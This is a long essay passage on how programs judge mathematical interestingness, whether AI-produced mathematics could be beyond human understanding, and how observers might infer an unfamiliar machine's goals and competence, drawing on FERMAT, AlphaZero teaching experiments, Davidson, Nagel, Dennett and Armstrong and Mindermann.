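Tsoukalas and colleagues used a program to search for measures of interestingness. Their FERMAT system has nine rules for making definitions, four for making conjectures, and an automatic prover. A language model writes short programs that score how interesting each new concept or conjecture is, and the search builds on the programs that lead to the best results. In one version, a language model also picks out useful pieces of successful programs for later programs to reuse.

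To decide which results were best, the researchers compiled 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from an introductory number theory book based on the training of the US olympiad team. They made a similar list of 67 for a number system with only 27 elements. FERMAT gets one point for producing an item on the list and none for anything else.

In 60-second runs that started from basic arithmetic, the program found an average of 4.4 items on the number theory list when it chose at random, and 8.6 when it used comprehensibility, the best of HR's measures. With the measures that FERMAT's search discovered, it found 22.4, or 24.0 with the reuse of old pieces, though the second figure varied a lot between repetitions. The advantage was much smaller in runs that started with only zero, equality and adding one, where the program found 8.2 items with comprehensibility and, with the discovered measures,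 10.2 without reuse and 9.6 with it.

Starting with the bare minimum, the system discovered addition, multiplication and divisibility. When it started with basic arithmetic, it also discovered powers and primes. But by the time it found the primes, it had accumulated so many concepts that it made little use of the primes. One of the best measures scored equality far too highly, which led to many redundant or empty statements.

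The discovered measures are clearly better than HR's at rediscovering the contents of a textbook. But a new theorem deeper than anything in the book would have earned no points, just like "n divides itself". The search would also have discarded any measure that ranked such theorems above the ones on the list.

### Learning from the theorems that mathematicians single out

Gangloff describes several systems from 2026 that still rely on a single criterion. One looks for theorems whose proofs are long compared with their statements, and others use the verdicts of AI critics. Exceptions to the first criterion are easy to find. A routine calculation can take pages to establish a short result, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines.

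Gangloff instead studied which theorems mathematicians choose to highlight. In Mathlib, Lean's shared library, he recorded whether the documentation listed a theorem as a main result, whether it appeared on one of four lists of important theorems, and whether it had a name, such as Fermat's little theorem. He then fitted a statistical model to features such as the length of the statement, the size of the proof and the depth of the earlier results it depends on.

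The model ranked a highlighted theorem above an ordinary one from the same area 78% to 83% of the time, depending on the type of highlighting. Guessing would achieve 50%, and ranking by the ratio of proof length to statement length achieved 67% to 69%. Information about how later theorems used a result did not improve the model's rankings. This means that much of what makes a theorem interesting to mathematicians is visible as soon as it is proved. For definitions, later use was a better guide than form. Gangloff suggests that an exploring program could keep a new definition provisionally and see what it is useful for.

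Mathematicians also agreed more than one might expect about what to highlight. A single set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the model's above-chance predictive power for all three kinds of highlighting, and areas such as algebra and probability didn't need separate weights. The same weights worked fairly well for important theorems in two libraries built by other communities, but poorly for named elementary laws, such as the commutative law.

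This could mean that some theorems are interesting in themselves, or only that mathematicians have had similar educations. Gangloff reasons that objective interestingness should still predict the choices of people outside a shared culture, whereas the culture itself should not. But he studied only human choices, so he doesn't think he can establish that interestingness is objective. A machine that had learned mathematics without human examples would be a good outsider to test. The language models he used as judges would not, because their main advantage over the statistical model was information about which theorems people teach and put on lists.

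### Looking for an alien interest

None of these programs produced something that people first rejected and later recognised as a great new branch of mathematics. This is only weak evidence that the programs had no alien interests, because the researchers were mostly looking for human ones. Lenat would have counted 60 losers among AM's concepts even if one of them would have fascinated some other kind of mathematician. Minimo's measure could in principle have led it anywhere, but the outside check on its progress used theorems that people had chosen.

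Without checking whether a program can rediscover mathematics that people already value, nobody can tell its new ideas from noise. When Lenat made his program AM choose its tasks at random, it produced many concepts that nobody wanted. The random choices explain these concepts much better than an alien taste would. A program that finds the primes without being told about them at least shows that its preferences can lead to something good.

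Known mathematics is a sensible way to test a program, but it would be a mistake to discard everything else the program finds. Researchers could use number theory to choose a measure of interestingness, then run the program in another subject and study the concepts that score highest before deciding whether they are any good.

Lenat gave his program AM some concepts from plane geometry. It came up with parallel lines and similar triangles, along with many relationships that have no common name, such as the one between two triangles that share an angle. Lenat doesn't claim that the unnamed relationships are valuable, but a list of right answers would have excluded results of this kind.

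Some of the programs' worst ideas are bad for reasons that have little to do with human taste. "n divides itself" doesn't distinguish any number from any other, and Minimo's long conjecture reduces to e = e. Any mathematician who accepted the same axioms could work that out. The numbers with exactly 14 divisors are harder to dismiss, because they form a well-defined class and the main complaint is that 14 seems arbitrary. It would help to have signs of mathematical depth that don't depend on human understanding, since an unfamiliar concept might look just as arbitrary at first.

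AM did explore one topic beyond what its author was looking for. The rule about extreme cases led it to the primes, which have very few divisors, but also to numbers with unusually many, such as 12, which has six, more than any smaller number. Lenat followed this up, reported a new result about such numbers, and counted it among AM's main successes. But the topic was not very alien to human mathematicians, since Srinivasa Ramanujan had published a long study of these numbers in 1915.

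## A mathematics that no human can interpret

Programs that choose their own questions have so far produced concepts that mathematicians can read, even if many are dull. But an AI could start from the axioms that people use, define its own objects, prove theorems about them and use those theorems to define more objects. After a few months it might have a library of several million theorems, all of which a proof checker accepts. Mathematicians might find that object 40,112 depends on 300 earlier objects, none of which resembles anything they know. They could confirm any step, but nobody could say what the library is about or why it matters.

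A library of mathematics that no human can interpret could be a great achievement or a huge collection of valid but worthless results. Knowing why people can't interpret it would help to tell which.

### Too long, not yet explained, or beyond human concepts

Each concept and step in the library might be ordinary, but there might be too many for anyone to read. In that case, shortening the proofs or dividing them among many readers would help, as it has with the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

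People might also be able to read the library but not yet explain it. In the sixteenth century, Italian algebraists had a formula for cubic equations that sometimes required square roots of negative numbers, which seemed impossible. For x³ = 15x + 4, it gives the cube root of 2 + √−121 plus the cube root of 2 − √−121. Rafael Bombelli showed in 1572 that these cube roots are 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. The √−1 terms cancel, leaving x = 4, which is correct because 64 = 60 + 4. People could follow the rules and check the answers more than two centuries before mathematicians learned to picture such numbers as points on a plane.

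The most radical possibility is that the library is beyond human concepts, so no amount of time or explanation would help. This would be very hard to establish, because a mathematician who has studied the library for six months without understanding it has good evidence that it is difficult but little evidence that nobody could ever explain it. Bombelli's contemporaries might have wrongly concluded that nobody could ever explain √−1.

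It is also hard to say exactly what "beyond human concepts" means here. The AI built everything from axioms that people wrote, so a reader could in principle translate any theorem into familiar terms by repeatedly replacing each term with its definition. But the translation could be too long to read. If each object's definition mentions the previous object twice, a statement about an object 40 levels up would unfold into 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) mentions of the object at the bottom, which would take about 35,000 years to read at one per second.

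The radical claim must therefore be that no short translation exists. Human mathematics also has many levels of definitions, each built on the last, but students get used to thinking about one level before they move on to the next, which they would never manage with this library.

### Ruelle's chimpanzee

*Post-human mathematics* (Ruelle, 2013) describes a mathematics that no human could interpret. Ruelle compares the belief that only people can be mathematically creative with vitalism, the belief that living matter contains a special force. Vitalism lost much of its appeal after Friedrich Wöhler synthesised urea in 1828. Chemists generally make organic compounds differently from living things, and Ruelle likewise expected creative computers to do mathematics in their own way. People have limited memories and make mistakes, so they write mathematics in units of a few lines, whereas a computer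 could handle units of 100,000 pages.

Ruelle suggests that such a computer might produce an interesting result with a proof that people can't understand. It might also produce an important theorem whose statement they can't understand, because it has no reasonably brief translation into human mathematical language. The computer might still convince people that the theorem matters by showing that it implies several conjectures they do understand. In the worst case, Ruelle thinks, people would watch a computer do mathematics much as a chimpanzee might watch a scientist read a book on Galois theory, an advanced branch of algebra.

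Ruelle also asks whether mathematics has a structure that doesn't depend on the human brain. Part of its structure may come from logic, because some theorems with short statements have only extremely long proofs. If a program could calculate, from the length of any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, it could settle whether the statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can settle this for every statement, so no program can calculate such a limit. Any mathematician, human or not, therefore has a reason to save useful results and reuse them. Ruelle attributes the rest of the structure to human preferences, such as a liking for short formulations, and leaves open which influence is stronger.

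Asvin G. (2025), in *The Second Machine Turn*, puts more weight on the shared problem. If each line of a 20-line proof could be any of 100 moves, there are 10^40 possible proofs, far too many to try. He argues that any mind needs concepts to search so many possibilities, because they replace long calculations with a few larger moves. This is a good reason to expect a capable machine's mathematics to have some organisation, but not to expect people to recognise it. Asvin G. himself worries that future intelligences might reason "past us".

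One of Ruelle's reasons for expecting a very different mathematics has become weaker since 2013. He relied on John von Neumann's comparison of brains, which do many things at once, with computers, which mostly do not. But today's language models run on chips that do many calculations at once, and they learn from human writing. Their mathematics probably starts closer to ours than Ruelle assumed, although this is less true of a system like Minimo, which starts with only axioms and an untrained model.

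Other writers have imagined milder cases. Diehl, in *The Future of Maths May Be Deeply Weird*, pictures a data centre that spends weeks on the Riemann hypothesis and returns a checked proof too alien for anyone to understand. Something like this has now happened, though people are making progress with the proof. In Scientific American's *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, Yang-Hui He says that he doesn't need to prove theorems himself because he just wants to know the answers, and that he can be moved by Bach's music without having composed it. He expects people to remain indispensable for interpreting results and deciding which are interesting. Nobody could do either job with the imagined library, or appreciate it as a listener appreciates Bach.

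### Thousands of "alien" axiom systems

An account posted online in early 2026 described a search that seemed to have found this sort of mathematics. In 2017 a programmer working with Stephen Wolfram had built an automatic theorem prover, which later became part of the software package Mathematica. They used it to work through possible axiom systems one by one and see what followed from each. Most produced nothing of interest. Group theory appeared at around number 30,000, Boolean logic at around 50,000, topology at around 200,000 and set theory at around 800,000. Thousands of unfamiliar systems in the same list seemed just as rich.

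The programmer spent about six months trying to understand these systems. One method was to use the lemmas that supported the most later steps in a proof as landmarks. He learned to manipulate the rules and could predict some of what they would do, but he never found a question that any of the systems answered, and he gave up.

This is a first-person recollection of real work and not a thought experiment. However, it includes no list of the systems and no exact standard of richness, so readers can't check the claim about thousands. The programmer did describe one of the systems, which has a single operation and, in the version that readers discussed, three axioms:

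- (a·b)·(b·a) = b
- (a·b)·b = b·(b·a)
- (a·(b·c))·c = b·(a·(c·a))

A reader, with help from Claude, gave these equations to another automatic prover. It proved in less than a tenth of a second that all objects in the system are equal. Here is a condensed version of its proof, where s stands for a·(a·b).

1. Put b·a and a·b into the second axiom in place of a and b. The first two axioms simplify the result to a·(a·b) = b·(b·a), so s stays the same when a and b swap places.
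2. Let t be (a·b)·a. The first axiom gives t·s = a and s·t = a·b. Putting t and s into the second axiom gives a·s = s·(a·b) and, after a swap, b·s = s·(b·a).
3. The second axiom says that s is also (b·a)·a. By step 1, (b·a)·s is therefore a·(a·(b·a)), which equals s·b by the third axiom.
4. The first axiom gives (s·(b·a))·((b·a)·s) = b·a. By steps 2 and 3, the left side is (b·s)·(s·b), which the first axiom says is s. So s = b·a.
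5. After a swap, s = a·b as well, so a·b = b·a. The first axiom then gives b = (a·b)·(b·a) = (b·a)·(a·b) = a.

The system therefore describes a world with only one object. The programmer had found no meaning in the system, and it had almost none. Counting its theorems would have made it look rich, since every equation is true when there is only one object.

One failure doesn't show that the other systems are empty, and somebody may have copied the equations wrongly. But the programmer chose to describe this example, so its failure makes the claim about thousands of rich systems much less convincing. A computer could screen out such cases by looking for at least two different objects that obey the axioms. Wolfram's single axiom for Boolean algebra passes this test, because "true" and "false" obey it. Some systems have only infinite examples, so a failed search through small ones would not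 be conclusive.

### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The idea of concepts completely beyond our own may make no sense. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, connects having concepts with having a language, so a completely alien set of concepts would need a language that we couldn't translate at all. He then considers a quick argument against the possibility of such a language. On this argument, any evidence that we could not interpret some activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity was not speech.

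Davidson thinks the conclusion is true but finds this way of reaching it unsatisfactory, because it more or less decrees that a language must be translatable. He wants an argument, and starts with the connection between speech and belief. People who assert that perseverance keeps honour bright must intend to present themselves as believing it, and it is hard to see how we could attribute such a specific belief and intention to them if we couldn't translate their words. Davidson admits that the case will remain obscure until someone says more about this connection.

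Davidson also considers an imagined chain of translators, in which we could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but we couldn't translate Plutonian. He asks how we would know that the Saturnians were translating. They might tell us so, but then we would have to wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

A second AI that offered to explain the imagined library would be in the Saturnians' position. We could partly test it, for instance by asking it to use the library to predict the answers to calculations we can do ourselves. Good predictions would show that it was getting something useful from the library, but not that its explanation was faithful.

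Davidson's argument is strongest against a machine that also invents its own logic. People would find files of symbols with no known rules, and would have no reason to call them theorems. The argument is weaker against the imagined library, because the library uses our axioms and the checker has already shown that its proofs follow the rules.

But the British Museum algorithm's endless list of trivial theorems would pass the same check. Validity shows that the symbols follow the rules, but not that they express an idea. Davidson's challenge therefore still partly applies, and anyone who says the library contains profound thought needs other evidence.

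### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in his 1986 book *The View from Nowhere*. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* describes the position Nagel attacks as roughly that nothing can exist unless someone like us, with mental capacities not significantly better or worse than Nagel's, could conceive of its existing. Nagel considers this a form of idealism because it ties what exists to what minds can grasp. Thomas explains in *Interpreting Nagel Mind and Cosmos* that Nagel sees no reason to limit reality to what we can grasp.

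Nagel asks us to imagine people who never develop beyond the mental age of nine. They can talk, count and argue, but they will never understand general relativity. If there were nobody else in the world, one of them might conclude that nothing exists beyond what they can conceive. They would be wrong, since space and time would still behave as the theory describes. Nagel thinks we have no better reason to assume that our own minds can grasp everything.

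This seems right as an argument about what exists. There could well be mathematical truths that no human could ever grasp. But it only partly answers Davidson, whose quick argument is about what could count as evidence of language. We know what the nine-year-olds are missing because we can look at their world from outside, but nobody can look at ours that way. The story also contains no adults for the children to interpret, so it doesn't show whether they could recognise a thought they couldn't understand.

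The reply is stronger if we add adults who discuss relativity. The nine-year-olds can't follow a word, but they see satellite navigation that works only because engineers have allowed for relativity. They could reasonably conclude that the talk was about something. They would also understand the adults' everyday conversation, so translation would fail only partly.

One could defend Davidson by saying that the talk is translatable in principle, because a nine-year-old's language can grow into an adult's. This happens with ordinary children, but Nagel's people never develop, and a translation none of them could ever learn would be of little use to them.

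The revised story succeeds because the adults produce results the children can check. If the adults discussed only matters that never affected the children's world, the children would have no such evidence, and Davidson's doubt would be reasonable. We would be in the same position with a library that never helped with a question whose answer people could check.

### Minsky on ideas that any mind would find

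Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave a different reason to doubt that another mind's mathematics would be completely foreign. In a 1985 essay about communicating with aliens, he argued that any developing intelligence will come across certain simple ideas, such as those of arithmetic, because they are so useful and have so few alternatives.

Minsky based this partly on an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the simplest possible computing machines in order. Among the first few thousand, some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything interesting all did much the same kind of counting. Minsky concluded that a mind that tries simple processes first will find arithmetic long before it finds any strange alternative that is nearly as useful.

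AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, provides some evidence that other minds will converge on human ideas. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal activity, although it was trained without human games. But AlphaZero had the same board, rules and aim as human players, and the researchers mostly tested for concepts that people already had. The result is therefore better evidence that similar problems lead to similar ideas than that every mind will converge on ours.

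Minsky's argument is also much stronger for the simple ideas at the bottom of the imagined library than for the complicated ones at the top. There are far more possible complicated ideas, so there is less reason to expect two minds to choose the same ones. Minsky applied the argument only to beings still concerned with survival, communication and control of the physical world, and he accepted that we might not sympathise with what they valued once they had moved beyond those concerns. Whether an idea counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, although that matters less for something as basic as counting.

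If the online account were right that there are thousands of equally rich systems, this would count against Minsky, because familiar mathematics would be only one of many. But the account's example collapses, so it is weak evidence against him. If Minsky is right, interpreters of an alien library could at least start by looking for arithmetic.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Experiments can help answer whether people can learn a machine's concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas in AlphaZero that did not appear in human games and tried to teach them to four of the world's best chess players. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, names the players as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave.

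The researchers found and selected the concepts in four steps.

1. They took chess positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The later version was stronger by 75 Elo points, which means that it would be expected to score about 61% against the other. Such positions were likely to involve something that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. In each position, AlphaZero had compared a preferred sequence of moves with several worse ones. The network represents each board as a long list of numbers, z. The researchers looked for a list of weights, v, such that the weighted sum v·z was at least as high at every point in the preferred sequence as at the matching point in the worse ones. (They reversed this for plans that avoid something.) They chose the v with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. Each v was a candidate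 concept.
3. They looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this "student" on some of the positions and tested it on others. Students trained in this way improved much more than students trained on random positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct v more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

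Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived both filters, so the survivors are a highly selected group. The rejected candidates aren't necessarily unteachable, since the paper links the 97.6% rejection rate to the rule that the student must not already know the concept. The method also misses any concept that simple weights can't represent.

Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

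| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). (The paper gives the fourth player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which fits 7 out of 16 but not 7 out of 15.) Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

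In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, provoking Black to push a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakened Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would lose without the pawn on h6. The grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" after seeing the calculations.

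The teaching worked less well for a concept that favoured space and active pieces over extra material and a safe king. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before the lesson but missed its move in another afterwards.

These results suggest that the players learned something, but the study was small and had no control group that tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's continuations in between. Schut and colleagues divided the puzzles at random, but there were so few that the second set might still have been easier. They also acknowledge that the lesson may have encouraged players to look for strange moves in general, though top grandmasters do this anyway.

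The average improvement was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but that seems too small for differences between concepts. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. Even at 0.3, the average would be more than twice the standard error, so chance alone is not a very good explanation. The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept.

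They also concede that it isn't obvious what the examples of one concept have in common. The grandmasters may therefore have learned to use an idea that nobody can yet put into words. This is encouraging, because people may be able to learn from a machine's examples, if they are good ones, before a good explanation exists. A mathematician might learn part of an unexplained theory by solving exercises the AI chose.

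The comparison with the imagined library is limited, however, because the library's readers wouldn't know what counted as an advantage. Everyone involved in the chess study knew that the aim was to win, and the grandmasters, who had spent their lives on the game, could appreciate a strange move once they saw the advantage it led to.

### Signs of depth that need no understanding

People who can't interpret a theory might still find measurable signs that it is worth studying. The simplest sign is a short theorem for which every known proof is long. Such a theorem condenses a lot of reasoning into a short statement, and a program can measure the lengths of the statement and its proofs without interpreting them.

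But the claim that the trillionth decimal digit of pi has a particular value is also short, and every known way of proving it takes a great deal of calculation, yet few people would call it deep. The measure also depends on which proofs people have found so far, since someone may later find a much shorter one. And the three-axiom system had a very short theorem, a = b, whose proof took the prover 23 lines. Even so, Gangloff found that comparing the two lengths identified the theorems that mathematicians highlight better than chance.

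A different sign of a lemma's importance is that many later proofs use it. The programmer who studied the alien axiom systems looked for such lemmas, which is a sensible way to look for the main ideas in an unfamiliar subject. But a simple fact such as a + 0 = a may appear in thousands of proofs because it is convenient. A program could also produce a group of theorems that are constantly used to prove each other but nothing else.

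A better measure would be how much work a lemma saves. Suppose a lemma has a 500-line proof and 40 later proofs each use it in one line. Together, the lemma's proof and its uses take 540 lines. Without the lemma, each of the 40 proofs would have to repeat the 500 lines, making 20,000 in total, so the lemma saves 19,460 lines. If a + 0 = a has a one-line proof, it saves nothing, even if 10,000 proofs use it.

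This measure would mislead if the library were badly written, because a lemma could appear to save a lot of work that a competent author would never have done. The needlessly long first version of the Riemann proof shows how large this effect could be. A researcher should therefore compress the library as much as possible before measuring the savings. Even then, the savings would show only that the lemma was important within the library, and the library might be elaborate but pointless.

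The most persuasive sign would be help with problems whose answers people can check, as in Ruelle's example of an impenetrable theorem that implies familiar conjectures. The square roots of negative numbers gained some acceptance this way, because calculations with them led to the answer 4 before anyone could say what they were. Researchers could test the imagined library by giving two copies of a theorem prover the same problems and computing time, but giving only one copy the library. If that copy solved many more problems, the library would contain something useful.

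Here too, researchers could easily be fooled. Someone could join three conjectures with "and" and call the result a theorem, which would imply all three but contain no new idea. Contradictory axioms would imply every conjecture, so they would look extraordinarily powerful until someone noticed the contradiction. A few familiar techniques among millions of useless theorems in the library could also account for all the improvement. Researchers could check for this by removing parts of the library and seeing which ones the prover needed.

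A library might be deep even if it solved no human problems. People would have chosen the test problems because they already cared about them, which would bring back task-selection bias. Measuring how much work the lemmas save avoids this bias but can't show that the library is about anything worthwhile. Helping to solve known problems is much stronger evidence, but a library could do this only if it were somehow connected to human mathematics.

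## Recognising competence when a system's goals are unknown

A checker had at least accepted the theorems in the imagined library. An observer of an unfamiliar machine may have only its behaviour to go on, without the rewards that a tester supplies in Legg and Hutter's measure. The observer must then use that behaviour to work out both what the machine's goals are and how well it achieves them.

Competence is much too easy to find if any goal counts. A stone can't play chess or add, but it would count as competent at lying still and, when kicked, at going wherever the kick sends it. Anyone can invent a goal that a given behaviour achieves, so according to the triviality objection, we learn nothing about a machine from hearing that it is competent at some unknown goal.

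### When it helps to talk about goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. An alternative, the physical stance, relies on the laws of physics and on what the thing is made of. Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but Dennett's condition is that attributing goals must help us predict something that we couldn't predict as well without them. A lectern fails this condition. Dennett joked that it might believe it stood at the centre of the civilised world and want above all to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put, but everyone already knew that it would.

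Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss some of his other examples in *Agents and Devices*. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, start heating" and "it wants the room to be at the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" is very short.

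Someone who knows only that AlphaGo's goal is to win can predict that it will beat an amateur, but not which moves it will make. Knowing a machine's goal is therefore most useful for predicting results. This helps when nobody can follow the machine's methods, as long as people can recognise the results it is aiming for.

### Twenty switches

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, proposed a measure of how strongly a system steers events towards a goal, which he called optimisation power. To use it, one ranks all the possible outcomes by how well they serve the goal and applies this formula:

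optimisation power = −log₂(share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

An outcome in the best half scores at least 1 bit and one in the best quarter scores at least 2 bits.

Suppose a machine sets a panel of 20 switches, each of which can be up or down, giving 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible patterns. An observer says beforehand that the machine's goal is one exact pattern, and the machine produces it. Only one pattern in 1,048,576 is that good, so the machine scores 20 bits. If the goal were instead to have as many switches up as possible, and the machine left 15 up, it would score 5.6 bits, because 21,700 patterns, about 2.1% of the total, are at least as good.

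Now suppose the observer waits until the machine has finished, then declares that whatever pattern it left was its goal. The formula still gives 20 bits, but it would do so for any pattern, even one produced by tossing coins. One correction is to subtract the number of bits needed to describe the goal. An arbitrary pattern takes about 20 bits to describe, one for each switch, so the corrected score is about zero.

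A goal with a short description earns some score even when the observer identifies it in hindsight. If "all up" took 5 bits to describe, a machine that left every switch up would still score 15. This correction depends on the choice of language, as Legg and Hutter's measure does. An observer whose language had a short word for the arbitrary pattern could therefore give the machine a high score.

Further observations can support a goal that someone proposed only after seeing the result. The observer could scramble the switches and see whether the machine restores the pattern. If it does this three times, the original result and the three restorations are together worth 80 bits. The observer subtracts the 20-bit description of the goal only once, which leaves 60 bits.

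But a panel with springs that pulled the switches back into the same pattern would also score 60 bits, so the score doesn't distinguish a system that pursues a goal from a mechanism that reliably ends up in the same state. The score also depends on a comparison with what would have happened anyway. If the observer treated a million places in a field as equally likely locations for the stone, it would score about 20 bits for staying where it is. That assumption would be wrong, because stones stay put unless something moves them.

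### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a test that makes this distinction. They describe a device by what it does in response to each input, and an agent by what it is trying to maximise. Their method starts with a 50% probability for each kind of system and updates it with Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

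The researchers tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device can respond only to its last move and to what is directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and more than 10^14 sets of rules. An agent wants one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest route to it, but sometimes makes mistakes. The researchers chose the triangle's moves, so they knew what sort of behaviour each path was meant to represent. The odds below follow from their figures.

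| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 100 million to 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon when 36 were enough | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy journey is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple set of reactions was unlikely to get there at all. The method can therefore recognise an agent that isn't very good at pursuing its goal.

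The random walk shows that the better of two descriptions may still be bad. Treating all four moves as equally likely would have predicted the walk slightly better than either the agent or the device description did.

In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The researchers had to allow for changes of goal, or their method would have favoured the device description.

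The main limitation for an observer who doesn't know the goal is that the researchers listed the possible goals in advance. Orseau and colleagues admit that the triangle that turned at walls looked as if it wanted to avoid them, but this goal wasn't on their list. They suggest that a more general version could consider every goal a computer could represent, treating those with longer descriptions as less likely from the start. Even then, the result would depend on what the observer counted. The agent description isn't penalised for the computation that planning takes, because the observer works out the best route. If devices were penalised for their computing time, almost anything might look like an agent. The researchers propose doubling the penalty for the length of a goal to compensate, which seems sensible but rather arbitrary.

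Assuming that planning takes no effort also causes problems when a machine is very capable. A computer can easily find the shortest route to a balloon, but nobody could work out the best moves for a machine that planned much better than its observers.

An observer could also interfere with the machine. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a definition from Kenton and colleagues, in which an agent is a system that would change its behaviour if it knew its decisions affected the world differently. For example, each of the 20 switches might control a lamp. If someone secretly reversed the wiring, springs would still pull the switches back to their old positions and produce the wrong lights. A machine whose goal was a particular pattern of lights, and which could see them, would change the switches until the pattern was right. Changing the switches in this way is better evidence of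 a goal than restoring them, and the observer can collect it without understanding why anyone would want those lights.

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that choosing the simplest goal that fits a system's behaviour isn't enough to identify its actual goal. Their paper is about machines learning what people want, but the argument also applies to people trying to infer a machine's goals.

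They divide a system into a reward function, which represents what it wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the system's mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour. The machine with the switches might want its pattern and plan well. It might want nothing and always produce the pattern out of habit. Or it might want to avoid the pattern but have a planner that always chooses the worst action. All three machines behave identically, and any goal fits any behaviour if one is free to choose the planner.

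It would be natural to reject the strange explanations as too complicated, but the proof shows that some of them are very simple. It works roughly like this:

1. Take the shortest combination of planner and goal that fits the behaviour. Applying the planner to the goal produces the behaviour, so anyone who has the combination can describe the behaviour with only a short extra instruction.
2. Give the system a reward of 1 for doing whatever it in fact does and 0 for anything else. Add a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This combination also needs only a short instruction beyond a description of the behaviour.
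3. The second combination is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one, so a preference for simplicity can't rule it out.

The reward in step 2 is the triviality objection in mathematical form, since it defines the system's goal as doing whatever the system does. The same reasoning applies to the machine with no goals and to the one that always acts against its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that reversing any goal and having the planner pursue the opposite of the goal it is given yields an explanation about as simple as the original. These results assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the preferred explanation is the shortest.

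They also conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is probably more complicated than these strange ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants would have to specify the size of each such bias. People from different cultures also disagree about what is rational, so the account would include details that the behaviour alone doesn't determine. These reasons are plausible, but even if the conjecture were false, choosing the simplest explanation would not identify the goal, because the reversed goal would remain a candidate.

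More observation can't solve the problem, because the proof assumes that the observer already knows what the system would do in every situation. Real observers know much less, so Dennett's condition still helps somewhat. "It wants whatever it does" is useless to someone who has seen only half of the behaviour, unless they have another way to predict the rest. The reversed goal is harder to dismiss, because it leads to the same predictions as the original.

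People nevertheless agree fairly often about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions about what people tend to want and how they go wrong, and that we can't have learned these from behaviour alone. Such assumptions may not hold for an unfamiliar machine. We also can't simply ask it what it wants because, as Davidson argued, we need some grasp of speakers' beliefs to interpret their words. The test with the balloons avoids the problem by assuming that an agent usually chooses the best action.

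The result weakens claims about competence less than claims about what a machine wants. A machine that reliably produces its pattern of switches can do so whether it loves the pattern, hates it or wants nothing. An observer could record this ability without knowing the machine's motives, but would still need a reason to care about the pattern or to treat it as a success.

### Sorting numbers and finding hidden habits

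Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, claim to have found unexpected competences in some of the simplest programs that computer science students learn, which put a list of numbers in order. They compare sorting with the way living tissue arranges itself. For example, when experimenters scramble a tadpole's facial features, the features move back towards their proper places as the tadpole becomes a frog. The researchers define a goal minimally, as a state that a system has some ability to reach despite obstacles.

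An ordinary sorting program controls the whole list. The researchers instead gave each number, which they called a cell, its own copy of a rule for when to swap places. They used three rules:

- In bubble sort, a cell swaps with a neighbour if the two are in the wrong order.
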